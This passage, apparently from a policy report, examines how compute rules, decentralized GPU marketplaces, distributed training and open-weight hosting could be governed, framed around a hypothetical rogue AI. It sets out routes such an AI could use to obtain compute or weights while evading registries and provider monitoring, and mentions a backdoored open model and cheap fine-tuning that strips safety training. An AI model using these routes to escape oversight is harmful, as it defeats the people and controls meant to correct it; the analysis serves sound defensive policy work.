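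An operator or supplier could also ask a US court to strike down the part of the rule that covers services one foreign company provides to another. Congress wrote the export control law for goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that it clearly lets BIS regulate such services. Lawmakers from both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Such a law would give a firmer legal basis to the restriction on Chinese customers, but not to the checks on all other customers.

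## Decentralized GPU marketplaces

A decentralized GPU marketplace is a network on which many independent owners rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip most AI systems run on, usually for crypto. These marketplaces resemble the one that *The Agent Economy* proposed for AI agents, but they already exist. Akash, io.net and Aethir are three of the better-known networks.

Know-your-customer proposals for cloud providers assume that one company owns the chips, signs the contract and can identify the customer. In a decentralized GPU marketplace, the chip owner, the website operator and the order-matching software may all be separate, so it is less obvious who should check the customer's identity.

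### How a rental works on Akash

Akash uses a reverse auction, in which the customer names a maximum price and the chip owners bid against one another for the work. Most of the owners appear to be businesses. Akash's *Core Concepts* defines a provider as a data centre, and Kraken, a crypto exchange that offers Akash's token AKT, describes the suppliers as independent data-centre operators. According to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a rental works as follows:

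1. The customer writes a file that lists the program to run, the memory and chips it needs, and the maximum price.
2. The customer pays a deposit of at least $5 or so into an escrow account, which holds the money until the provider earns it. The deposit is in ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar. Customers buy ACT with a card or obtain it by destroying some AKT.
3. The order appears on Akash's blockchain for about five minutes. Bids usually arrive within two.
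4. The customer accepts a bid. This creates a lease and reserves the provider's hardware.
5. The customer sends the provider detailed instructions. The provider's machine downloads the program in a container, a package that keeps it separate from other programs on the same machine, and starts it within about a minute.
6. The escrow account pays the provider roughly every six seconds. The lease ends when the customer closes it, the provider closes it or the money runs out.

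At the winning price in Akash's example, a $5 deposit would last just under an hour. (Akash calculates more than eight hours, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) When the deposit is gone, the container stops immediately. A rogue AI that lost access to its funds would therefore soon lose its rented machine too, without anyone having to identify it.

The blockchain shows the order, the price and the addresses of both parties. The detailed instructions go straight to the provider, although Akash's *Architectural Overview* describes them as a public document on the blockchain. An investigator could probably see which provider was serving a particular crypto wallet, but would need other records to learn who owned the wallet or what the program did.

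### Who gets checked and who is in charge

The three companies' published checks apply mainly to people who earn money from the network. Aethir requires everyone to pass an identity check before claiming or withdrawing tokens earned through its products. According to Aethir's *Complete KYC Verfication*, an outside firm compares an identity document with a live image of the person. Aethir does this to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, which may be why the check comes when people withdraw tokens.

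Akash's Homenode programme lets people rent out gaming cards from home. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require these suppliers to register a name, an email address and a crypto wallet, and to declare that they are not on the US sanctions list and have no prohibited link to a sanctioned country. These terms do not govern customers who rent chips. The published steps for a rental do not include an identity check by the network itself, though a bank will normally have identified anyone who pays by card.

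io.net's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to collect names, postal addresses and phone numbers. Permission to collect a name is much weaker than a duty to verify it.

Akash and Aethir both exclude Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and parts of Ukraine under Russian occupation. Neither names China, so these exclusions would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that it is not allowed to buy. The exclusions do show that both companies pay attention to US sanctions. Aethir went further and barred Americans from collecting rewards for running checker nodes, which monitor its network, according to its archived page *Do I need to KYC*.

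Control over each network is also more concentrated than the word "decentralized" suggests. Overclock Labs, the American company behind Akash, owns the trademarks and the Homenode website. It can remove home suppliers' devices and stop their payments without notice. Akash's *Terms of Service* for AkashChat, a website for using AI models, allow the company to review what users write and suspend their accounts.

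Akash's software is open source, and AKT holders can vote on changes to it and to the network's fees. Akash could therefore keep running if Overclock Labs closed, at least for customers and providers who did not depend on the company's websites.

io.net and Aethir look more like ordinary companies. io.net's customers and suppliers both use the company's own portal. An unsigned website that rates crypto projects, ownyourmind, reports that io.net can block devices, decide which machine gets which job and change the tests that suppliers must pass. It also reports that payments pass through io.net's own system. The website is a weak source, but these powers would be normal for a company that sells computing under its own name. Aethir describes itself as connecting each client with nearby chip owners and adding capacity when the client needs more. Whoever assigns the capacity can presumably also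 refuse to assign it.

### How many chips the networks have

Aethir advertises the most precise-looking total. Its marketing article *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026) lists nearly 440,000 GPUs in the summary but around 440,000 "GPU containers" in the main text. One chip can run several containers, and one container can use several chips, so the number of chips can't be worked out from the number of containers.

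According to the article, the total is spread across 94 countries and more than 200 locations, an average of up to 2,200 containers per location. If each container were one chip, the average location would be a substantial data centre, which is possible but does not fit well with the picture of many small owners.

Only "thousands" of the 440,000 are Nvidia H100s, H200s, B200s or other high-performance chips. If that means fewer than 10,000, they make up less than 2.3 percent of the total. Aethir may therefore have fewer high-end chips worldwide than the 16,384 H100s Meta used two years earlier, in 2024, to train Llama 3.1 405B.

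The others are probably weaker chips, and many may be gaming cards, since Aethir also serves the gaming industry. Akash's Homenode accepts two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which have 24 and 32 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and much faster connections to neighboring chips.

A claimed chip may also not exist. These networks often pay owners in tokens for connecting hardware, so people can profit by registering hardware that doesn't exist. In April 2024, people seeking these rewards registered large numbers of fake chips with io.net. The number of connected chips fell steeply after the company tightened its tests, although some of the missing machines were real and just didn't have the new software yet. Akash apparently expects similar fraud, because its Homenode terms let it stop paying for devices with misrepresented specifications or software that makes them look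 like other hardware.

Even a real chip may be idle, already rented or switched off. Aethir reports a combined total of more than 150 clients and partners, but not how many chips they rent. A regulator would find it more useful to know how many high-end chips are verified, online and free to rent. Aethir's advertised total of chips is only a very loose upper limit on that number.

### Training a model on scattered chips

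The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange data, so many laws and proposals are based on the assumption that the developer needs a large data centre, which a government can find from satellite images or its electricity use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests this assumption with a computer simulation. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI development.

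The simulation places severe limits on a developer who wants to avoid regulation. Each site can have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the strictest treaty proposal. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a modern data centre. Training can last up to 740 days.

The simulated developer copes by having its sites communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, often about 20 in Rahman's cheapest designs. It then calculates how its copy has changed, compresses the changes to about 1/150 of their size and sends them out. The network averages the changes from all sites, and every site continues training from a model updated with that average.

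This saves bandwidth but wastes computing. Rahman estimates the loss as follows:

*useful computing = operations performed × η*

*η = η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub>*

The efficiency factor η lies between 0 and 1. Its first component, η<sub>H</sub>, accounts for the loss from letting copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, usually 2 to 10 percent. The second, η<sub>comp</sub>, accounts for the loss from compression, about 1 percent. The third, η<sub>rep</sub>, accounts for the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. It falls from 0.90 with a few sites to 0.15 with many, so averaging causes most of the loss in large networks. A fourth component applies if one copy of the model is spread over several sites.

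Rahman then applies a second correction, χ, for the limited memory at each site. A site that can't hold a large model must train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. The resulting figure is the amount of ordinary, well-planned training that would produce an equally good model.

| Target (operations) | Rule with that threshold | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary training |
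|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Proposed treaty | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Llama 3.1 405B) | None | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

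For the EU threshold, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, so only about 23 percent of the work (η × χ) contributes to the quality of the model. Training at that scale costs about three times as much as in a single data centre, which a determined developer might accept.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. But by the simulation's own quality measure, the $3.8 billion network achieves the equivalent of only 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a third of the estimated computing behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Rahman considers this measure too pessimistic when developers train models on moderately more data than is efficient, as they often do.

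The larger networks are also far larger than any that researchers have tried. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about half the threshold in the strictest proposal. It performed better than the simulation assumed in some respects, especially compression, so the estimates could be wrong in either direction.

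The developer Rahman describes buys the hardware and controls every site. A customer on a GPU marketplace would have to find 34 owners who each had 16 suitable chips and keep renting from them for two years, and any owner could end a lease. Training with DiLoCo can continue if some sites are lost, but each additional owner might notice something and report it. Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers for this reason, and also recommends surprise inspections and a registry of chips that can prove their location. Rahman rejects limits on home internet speeds as an extreme burden on the public, and expects monitoring of internet traffic to fail because training uses so little.

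### Running a copy of an existing model

A rogue AI already has its weights, so it needs only enough computing power to run them (inference), not to train a new model.

Training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while generating a token takes about 2 per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 810 billion operations to generate a token, and its training took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much computing as its training did, which would take almost 1,500 years at 1,000 tokens per second.

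Separate copies of a model can run in different countries without exchanging data, though the chips that hold one copy must be closely connected. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B fits on one server with eight H100s, and a trillion-parameter model fits on two such servers.

Together, those two servers have exactly 16 H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Rahman would require registration only for clusters that exceed either amount, and considers it an advantage that research workstations and ordinary inference servers fall well below the threshold. A registry designed to catch secret training would therefore miss a rogue AI whether it ran a single copy of itself or a hundred copies in a hundred unconnected data centres.

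Gaming cards are a poor substitute for such servers. The same trillion-parameter model would fill 42 RTX 4090s, and if each card were in a different home, each new token would have to pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of 100 milliseconds between homes, as in Rahman's simulation, one token would take more than four seconds. A single card could run a model with up to about 20 billion parameters, so home suppliers matter more for small models than for the most capable ones.

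For a large model, the relevant part of the market is therefore the owners of high-end servers, and there are fewer of them. If each chip costs $25,000, as Rahman assumes, a server with eight H100s costs about $328,000. Most people who own that much equipment have a registered business, a lease on a building and an electricity contract.

### The claim that no government can reach them

Some crypto investors promote these networks as beyond the reach of any government. Aethir comes close to the same claim in a February 2026 marketing article, where it calls its infrastructure "immune to geopolitical risks" and promises to help customers "circumvent GPU export controls". In the same article, Aethir also says it complies with local regulations.

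The claim of immunity from geopolitics is partly true, because if one country banned chip rental, owners in the other 93 could continue. But every owner is subject to the law of the country where the chips are, and US export law can apply to American chips abroad. The article appeared nine months before the November 2026 rule, which covers some rentals in foreign data centres. Aethir's ban on users from sanctioned countries is also hard to reconcile with the claim.

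Financial regulators have already had to decide who is responsible for a service that claims to have nobody in charge. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) deals with services that trade or lend crypto through programs on a blockchain. FATF's standards apply to people who control such a service or have enough influence over it. They don't apply to the software itself. The July report divides these services into three groups:

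- Some have controllers whom the authorities can identify. Countries should always regulate them.
- Others clearly have controllers, but nobody can establish who they are. The standards apply in principle, though enforcement may be impossible.
- A third group is truly decentralized, with no person in control. The standards do not cover these services, and governments have to work through the regulated companies around them.

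FATF advises supervisors to ignore the label "decentralized" and look at who controls a service in practice. It lists signs of control, such as the ability to change the software or fees, decide who may take part, or collect much of the income. Running the main website or employing the developers can also count. Votes by token holders don't prove that a service is decentralized, since a few people may own most of the tokens. In one of FATF's examples, fewer than 1 percent of wallets hold a majority of the votes.

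By these criteria, io.net and Aethir would probably belong in the first group. Akash is harder to place because, although Overclock Labs controls important websites, the classification of the network as a whole would depend on who holds the votes and whether anyone can override them.

A US court has faced this problem in a crypto case. The founders of bZeroX, an American company that ran a crypto trading service, handed control to an organisation of token holders called Ooki DAO. They openly promoted the change as a way to avoid regulation, while keeping influence through their tokens. The US derivatives regulator sued, and in June 2023 a federal judge ruled that the organisation counted as a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so the ruling carries limited weight as a precedent.

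FATF's rules would not solve the problem of anonymous chip rental, even if every country followed them, because they cover financial services and renting out a chip is not one. FATF explicitly excludes blockchain projects that don't provide financial services. A regulator might still argue that Akash provides one when it exchanges AKT for ACT or holds customers' deposits. A government would need a separate law to require identity checks for the rental itself, though it could use FATF's test to decide who must carry them out.

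Enforcement is also rare where the standards do apply. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions on decentralized finance, 132 had not identified any service on their territory that fell under the standards. Four had introduced a licensing or registration requirement, and two had licensed or registered a service.

### The chokepoints that remain

The data-centre owner is the most direct chokepoint. The owner can stop a container within seconds, and a government that knows the address can send an inspector. A law could require owners to identify customers themselves or accept orders only through a marketplace that does. An owner in a lenient country may ignore requests from abroad, as bulletproof web hosts do, though fewer countries have enough high-end chips for this to matter.

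The owners also need ordinary money to pay for electricity, rent and staff. Those paid in tokens must usually sell them on an exchange such as Kraken, which must follow the rules of the countries where it is licensed. An exchange could refuse tokens from providers that serve unidentified customers. This would slowly put pressure on providers, but it would not stop a particular rental. FATF warns that such controls may weaken as people start to spend crypto without converting it.

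Stablecoin issuers can act faster, as Tether did when it froze wallets at Garantex. Such freezes would help with a marketplace that takes payment in Tether's token. They would help less with Akash, because the network's own software issues its ACT credit and there is apparently no outside issuer who could freeze it. If a customer bought AKT with a stablecoin, though, the stablecoin's issuer could have frozen those funds before the purchase.

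The companies behind the networks control the websites, the customer accounts and, at io.net and Aethir, probably the assignment of chips. Pressure on these companies would affect customers in every country at once. It would be less effective at Akash, because the software is open source and someone else could set up another website for the same network. The new operator would meet several of FATF's criteria for control.

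Chip supply is the chokepoint that takes longest to have an effect, but it is also the hardest for marketplaces to replace. A marketplace can spread its contracts over 94 countries, but its best chips still come from Nvidia. Under the November rule, a data centre that rents out its chips anonymously may find it harder to get the next generation, though the chips it already has will keep working for years.

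### Whether restricted customers have moved there

The best-documented rentals of restricted chips by Chinese companies were in ordinary data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. A company that needs 2,300 Blackwell chips in one place has good reason to deal directly with a large provider, which can offer fast connections and an enforceable contract. In the accounts published so far of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Alibaba, the agents did not use a GPU marketplace either.

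Aethir presents export controls as a reason to become a customer, but its article doesn't name any client that moved for that reason or give rental volumes before and after a restriction. The article is evidence that a seller sees or hopes for demand, but it isn't enough to calculate a leakage rate.

Akash offers a better chance of measuring displacement because its leases are on a public blockchain. Researchers could compare the number of high-end chips under lease, and the prices paid, before and after the US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A sudden rise in both would suggest displacement but not prove it, because demand for AI chips is growing anyway and the blockchain does not record customers' nationality.

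## Open-weight models on foreign hosts

A rogue AI could download an open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one. If its own weights were public, it could also download another copy of itself whenever it lost one. A government might respond to an incident by restricting open weights at home, but Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, so whether this worked would depend on suppliers outside its control.

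### Publishing, storing and running a model

A ban could apply to developers who publish weights, hosts that store them for download, or companies that run the models for paying users.

Before a developer publishes a model, the only copies are normally on servers it controls, so a ban on publishing can keep the weights out of circulation unless someone steals them. A developer could move abroad to escape the ban, but it would have to bring its staff and keep its access to chips, and its home country might still claim authority over it. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal anyway and had it reversed, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. More likely, the developer would stay and users would turn to models from countries without a ban.

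Hosting weights takes only disk space and an internet connection, and even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single hard drive. If one country made its hosts delete a model, a host elsewhere could offer it the same day, and users would only have to change a web address. File-sharing networks, on which users download pieces of a file from one another, don't need a central host.

A foreign service needs AI chips to run a large model for customers, so it can take on displaced customers only as fast as it finds spare chips. US rules on chip rental cover some of the chips abroad. Customers could also run models themselves. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of smaller models on home computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

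A rogue AI would probably prefer downloading a model's weights to using the model through a paid service. A company that runs a model for customers can inspect their requests and close their accounts, but it can't do this when a copy runs on someone else's server.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Withdrawing a model after its release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, adds that users can bypass a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples).

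Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to break a model's safety training. The experiment also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness. But OpenAI can screen the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the service, while nobody can do that for a model a user has already downloaded.

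Microsoft and Nvidia say in a joint paper on the risks of open models that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The companies advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file matches the one the developer published.

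Checking a model's signature would matter more if a ban pushed users towards obscure hosts. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small open models. When triggered, the altered model leaked a project's login credentials. A user who downloads from an unknown site after a ban runs a greater risk of getting such a file, unless the original signature is still available to check it against.

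### Hugging Face, ModelScope and the companies that run models

Hugging Face, an American company, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Many are adaptations of other people's models, so one popular release can have many descendants under different names. An American ban on storing a model could make Hugging Face delete the original quickly, but finding every descendant would take longer.

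ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022, offers the same kind of service from China. Users in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face without a VPN or a mirror site since 2023, so ModelScope has a home market that does not depend on American hosts. An American order would not bind it directly. Washington could pressure Alibaba through sanctions, but those would affect Alibaba's large trading business as well as ModelScope.

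Other companies run open models on their own chips and charge by the token. OpenRouter, an American service, passes customers' requests to many models. A ban on running certain models would be easiest to enforce against intermediaries like OpenRouter, because they advertise what they offer and keep billing records.

### How far American companies depend on Chinese models

In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the U.S. House of Representatives, reported that the models were widely used across the American economy. According to Uren (2026), 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

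The lawmakers warn that OpenRouter's data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it omits companies that run a model on their own machines. The data could also overstate it, because it omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models. OpenRouter's figure is good evidence that those developers use Chinese models heavily, but it is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

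Token counts also make cheap models look more important than spending would. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every American model on OpenRouter were closed and cost 30 times as much per token as open ones, open models with 60 percent of the tokens would account for less than 5 percent of spending.

The committees examined three companies in detail:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support. Its chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.
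- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, approved several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats their output as untrusted and checks that the files are genuine.

All three said they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren finds the committees vague about the security risks because their main warning, that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems, applies to any AI system.

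Dependence on Chinese models extends beyond the United States. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026, received government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen.

Users can depend on open models only if these stay close to the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap differ. The research institute Epoch AI, cited in CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more recent but rough estimate of about six months and predicts that the gap will stay there.

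If a closed model caused an incident through some new ability, an open model with the same ability might be available for download three to six months later. A ban on publishing such models would have to take effect in the countries that matter before then.

### What an American ban could and could not do

American officials discussed measures in 2026 including emergency powers over transactions that involve Chinese models, a ban on government use, disclosure rules and warning letters from regulators, according to Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Other proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, signed a letter against broad restrictions.

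Garbarino and Moolenaar's 12 recommendations include narrower restrictions, most of which concern federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Private companies such as Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support. The two lawmakers also want a national programme to develop American open models, with public computing power and government customers.

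Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. To show how much easier it is to control a closed model, he opens with a case in which the US government had to write to only one company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

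To restrict an open model, the government would have to deal with everyone who holds a copy. It could still order American developers not to publish new weights and make Hugging Face and American cloud companies remove existing models. It could also forbid payments to a Chinese developer. These measures would affect most ordinary business use, because companies like DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and known addresses.

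They would do much less about a copy on a private server. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises some of the difficulties, asking how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own machines, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a descendant of one hosted in Europe.

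A ban would be particularly hard to apply to models derived from the banned ones. Anysphere disclosed only after releasing its model that it had built it on Kimi, and Rakuten's use of DeepSeek was discovered by inspecting the model's files. Developers could escape a ban on only the original models by making small changes to them. To enforce a ban on all derived models, regulators would need a reliable way to trace a model's origins, and an honest company might not know the origins of a model it had bought.

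A ban would also take useful tools from people who obey it. In a survey that the start-up investor Y Combinator cited while lobbying against restrictions, nearly half the founders who responded said they used open-weight models in their products. A more direct example is Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to investigate a July 2026 intrusion after closed models had refused to help.

### Age-verification laws and measured displacement

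Critics of model restrictions often predict that users would move to places with less supervision. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* argues that broad controls would cause arbitrage between jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go. Gomes makes the same prediction and supports it with cases of chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These findings show that some people evade restrictions, but not what share of the model use stopped by restrictions would reappear elsewhere.

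American age-verification laws for pornography are a comparable case whose effects have been measured. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring sites with a substantial amount of pornography to check that visitors were adults, and other states passed similar laws. Pornhub, the dominant site, complied by checking ages in Louisiana and blocking visitors from many of the other states. XVideos, a large rival run from the Czech Republic, did not comply.

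Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google Trends, which shows how common a search term is in each state. They compared states that had passed laws with a weighted mix of states that had not, chosen to match the earlier pattern of searches. The difference after the law gives an estimate of its effect. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many different technical choices. Three months after the laws, they found these changes:

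| Search term | Change in searches |
|---|---|
| The dominant compliant site | −51% |
| The dominant non-compliant site | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

The 51% fall in searches for the compliant site and the 48.1% rise in searches for the other site have different bases, so dividing 48.1 by 51 gives the correct leakage rate, 0.94, only if both sites started with equally many searches. If people had searched for the compliant site 100 times and the other site 50 times, searches for the first would fall by 51 and searches for the second would rise by about 24, which gives a rate of 0.47.

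Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Regular visitors may type a site's address directly, and smaller sites may have gained visitors whom the study did not count. Someone who used a VPN to reach the compliant site may have appeared to Google to be in another state. The data cannot separate children, whom the laws were meant to keep out, from adults who did not want to show identification.

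The comparison with AI models works best for downloads. A person who wants a free file and finds one host blocked can switch to another within minutes, much as visitors did here, and the laws punished websites, not their users. The comparison works less well for companies that run models in their products, because they have contracts and legal departments and would lose more by breaking the law. Large models also need expensive hardware, whereas a video plays on any phone. The study suggests that many private users would get around a ban on storage alone, but it does not estimate the size of this effect for AI.

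### China's draft export rules

Displaced users also need a foreign supplier that is willing and allowed to serve them. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of them and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

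One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture and methods of training. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

The entry covers a model that meets any one of the conditions, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal, ChinaTalk and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) all confirm. Some press summaries could be read as saying that a model must meet all of them, in which case the entry would cover no released model. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by October 20, 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of the threshold.

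Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to reach two trillion. A developer could also choose to keep a model just below that threshold.

The ranking condition could cover many more models. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms without naming any. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide. Rankings often differ, so developers might not know whether their models needed a licence until the ministry told them.

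Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". A model would be exempt from this licence requirement if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, or if the data is legally public. It might still need a licence because of its size or ranking.

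### Open release and online access under the draft

The rules distinguish between using a model and obtaining its technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin describe the proposed treatment as follows:

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
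| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but automatic authorisation may be available |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic authorisation may be available |

The treatment of new open releases matters most for a foreign ban. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, but new weights are not public until a developer uploads them. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the Commerce Ministry said it would clear licences for open-source technology immediately on filing. If it keeps that promise, developers would have to notify the ministry but could still publish. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted in the same article, said it was unclear what the process would mean in practice.

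ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final, because anything released by then should fall outside them. The draft could therefore temporarily increase the supply of large open models.

The exemption for online access encourages Chinese companies to sell a service instead of handing over weights. Foreign customers would then depend on a company that could cut them off, on its own or on Beijing's orders. A rogue AI could still send requests to a Chinese service, but could not copy the model and run it elsewhere.

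One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16, 2026. Exporters must now register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of it. Greenberg Traurig stresses in *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) that the duty includes exports already under way. The ministry uses registration to learn what is leaving the country, but registration is not a licence. The form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

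The rest of the draft was apparently not yet final in early December 2026. The consultation closed on November 15. Akin's article of November 20 and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, both describe the draft as a proposal, though the firms may have written them before those dates. The interim registration lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

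### Whether China would always supply what others ban

Opponents of an American ban can argue that Chinese developers would keep publishing open models anyway. This is effectively right for models already in circulation, which users can run without the developer. Even if China's government completely reversed its policy on open models, DeepSeek V3 and its descendants would remain on servers around the world.

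Whether the claim holds for future models depends on both the developers and the Chinese government. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, apparently for business reasons. By late July, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* later described the October draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

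The draft does not yet stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models abroad. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop these releases but is not doing so now. China has good reasons to let them continue. Open releases have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, and they spread Chinese technology to countries that cannot train their own models. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation that Homeland Security News Wire expects to spread Chinese AI abroad.

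A policy change in Beijing would have a large effect, because Chinese laboratories provide practically all the up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish American alternatives, but Uren considers them weaker. If China withheld its best new models, users would have to wait for these companies to catch up or use older ones.

Beijing's reasons for doing this might differ from those that would move Washington after an incident. ChinaTalk classes the controls on large models mainly as intellectual property protection, although Xi treats that as part of national security. A government with this aim might restrict only the models that give it a commercial or strategic advantage and let developers release weaker ones freely. The thresholds would also miss many models that a rogue AI could use. A trillion-parameter model has half the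 parameters needed to trigger the size condition, so its developer could publish it without a licence unless it ranked in the top ten or met one of the other conditions.

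## How the crackdown on tax havens became an international standard

Tax havens attracted hidden money long before crypto or AI chips existed. Economists have measured how the havens' customers responded to treaties that covered only some countries and to a common standard that most of the world later adopted.

Keeping money abroad is legal if the owner declares the income at home. French banks report their customers' interest and dividends to the French tax office, but Swiss banks used to keep foreigners' accounts secret, so French customers could leave the income off their tax returns. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that owners hid 90 to 95 percent of offshore financial wealth from tax authorities in 2007–08.

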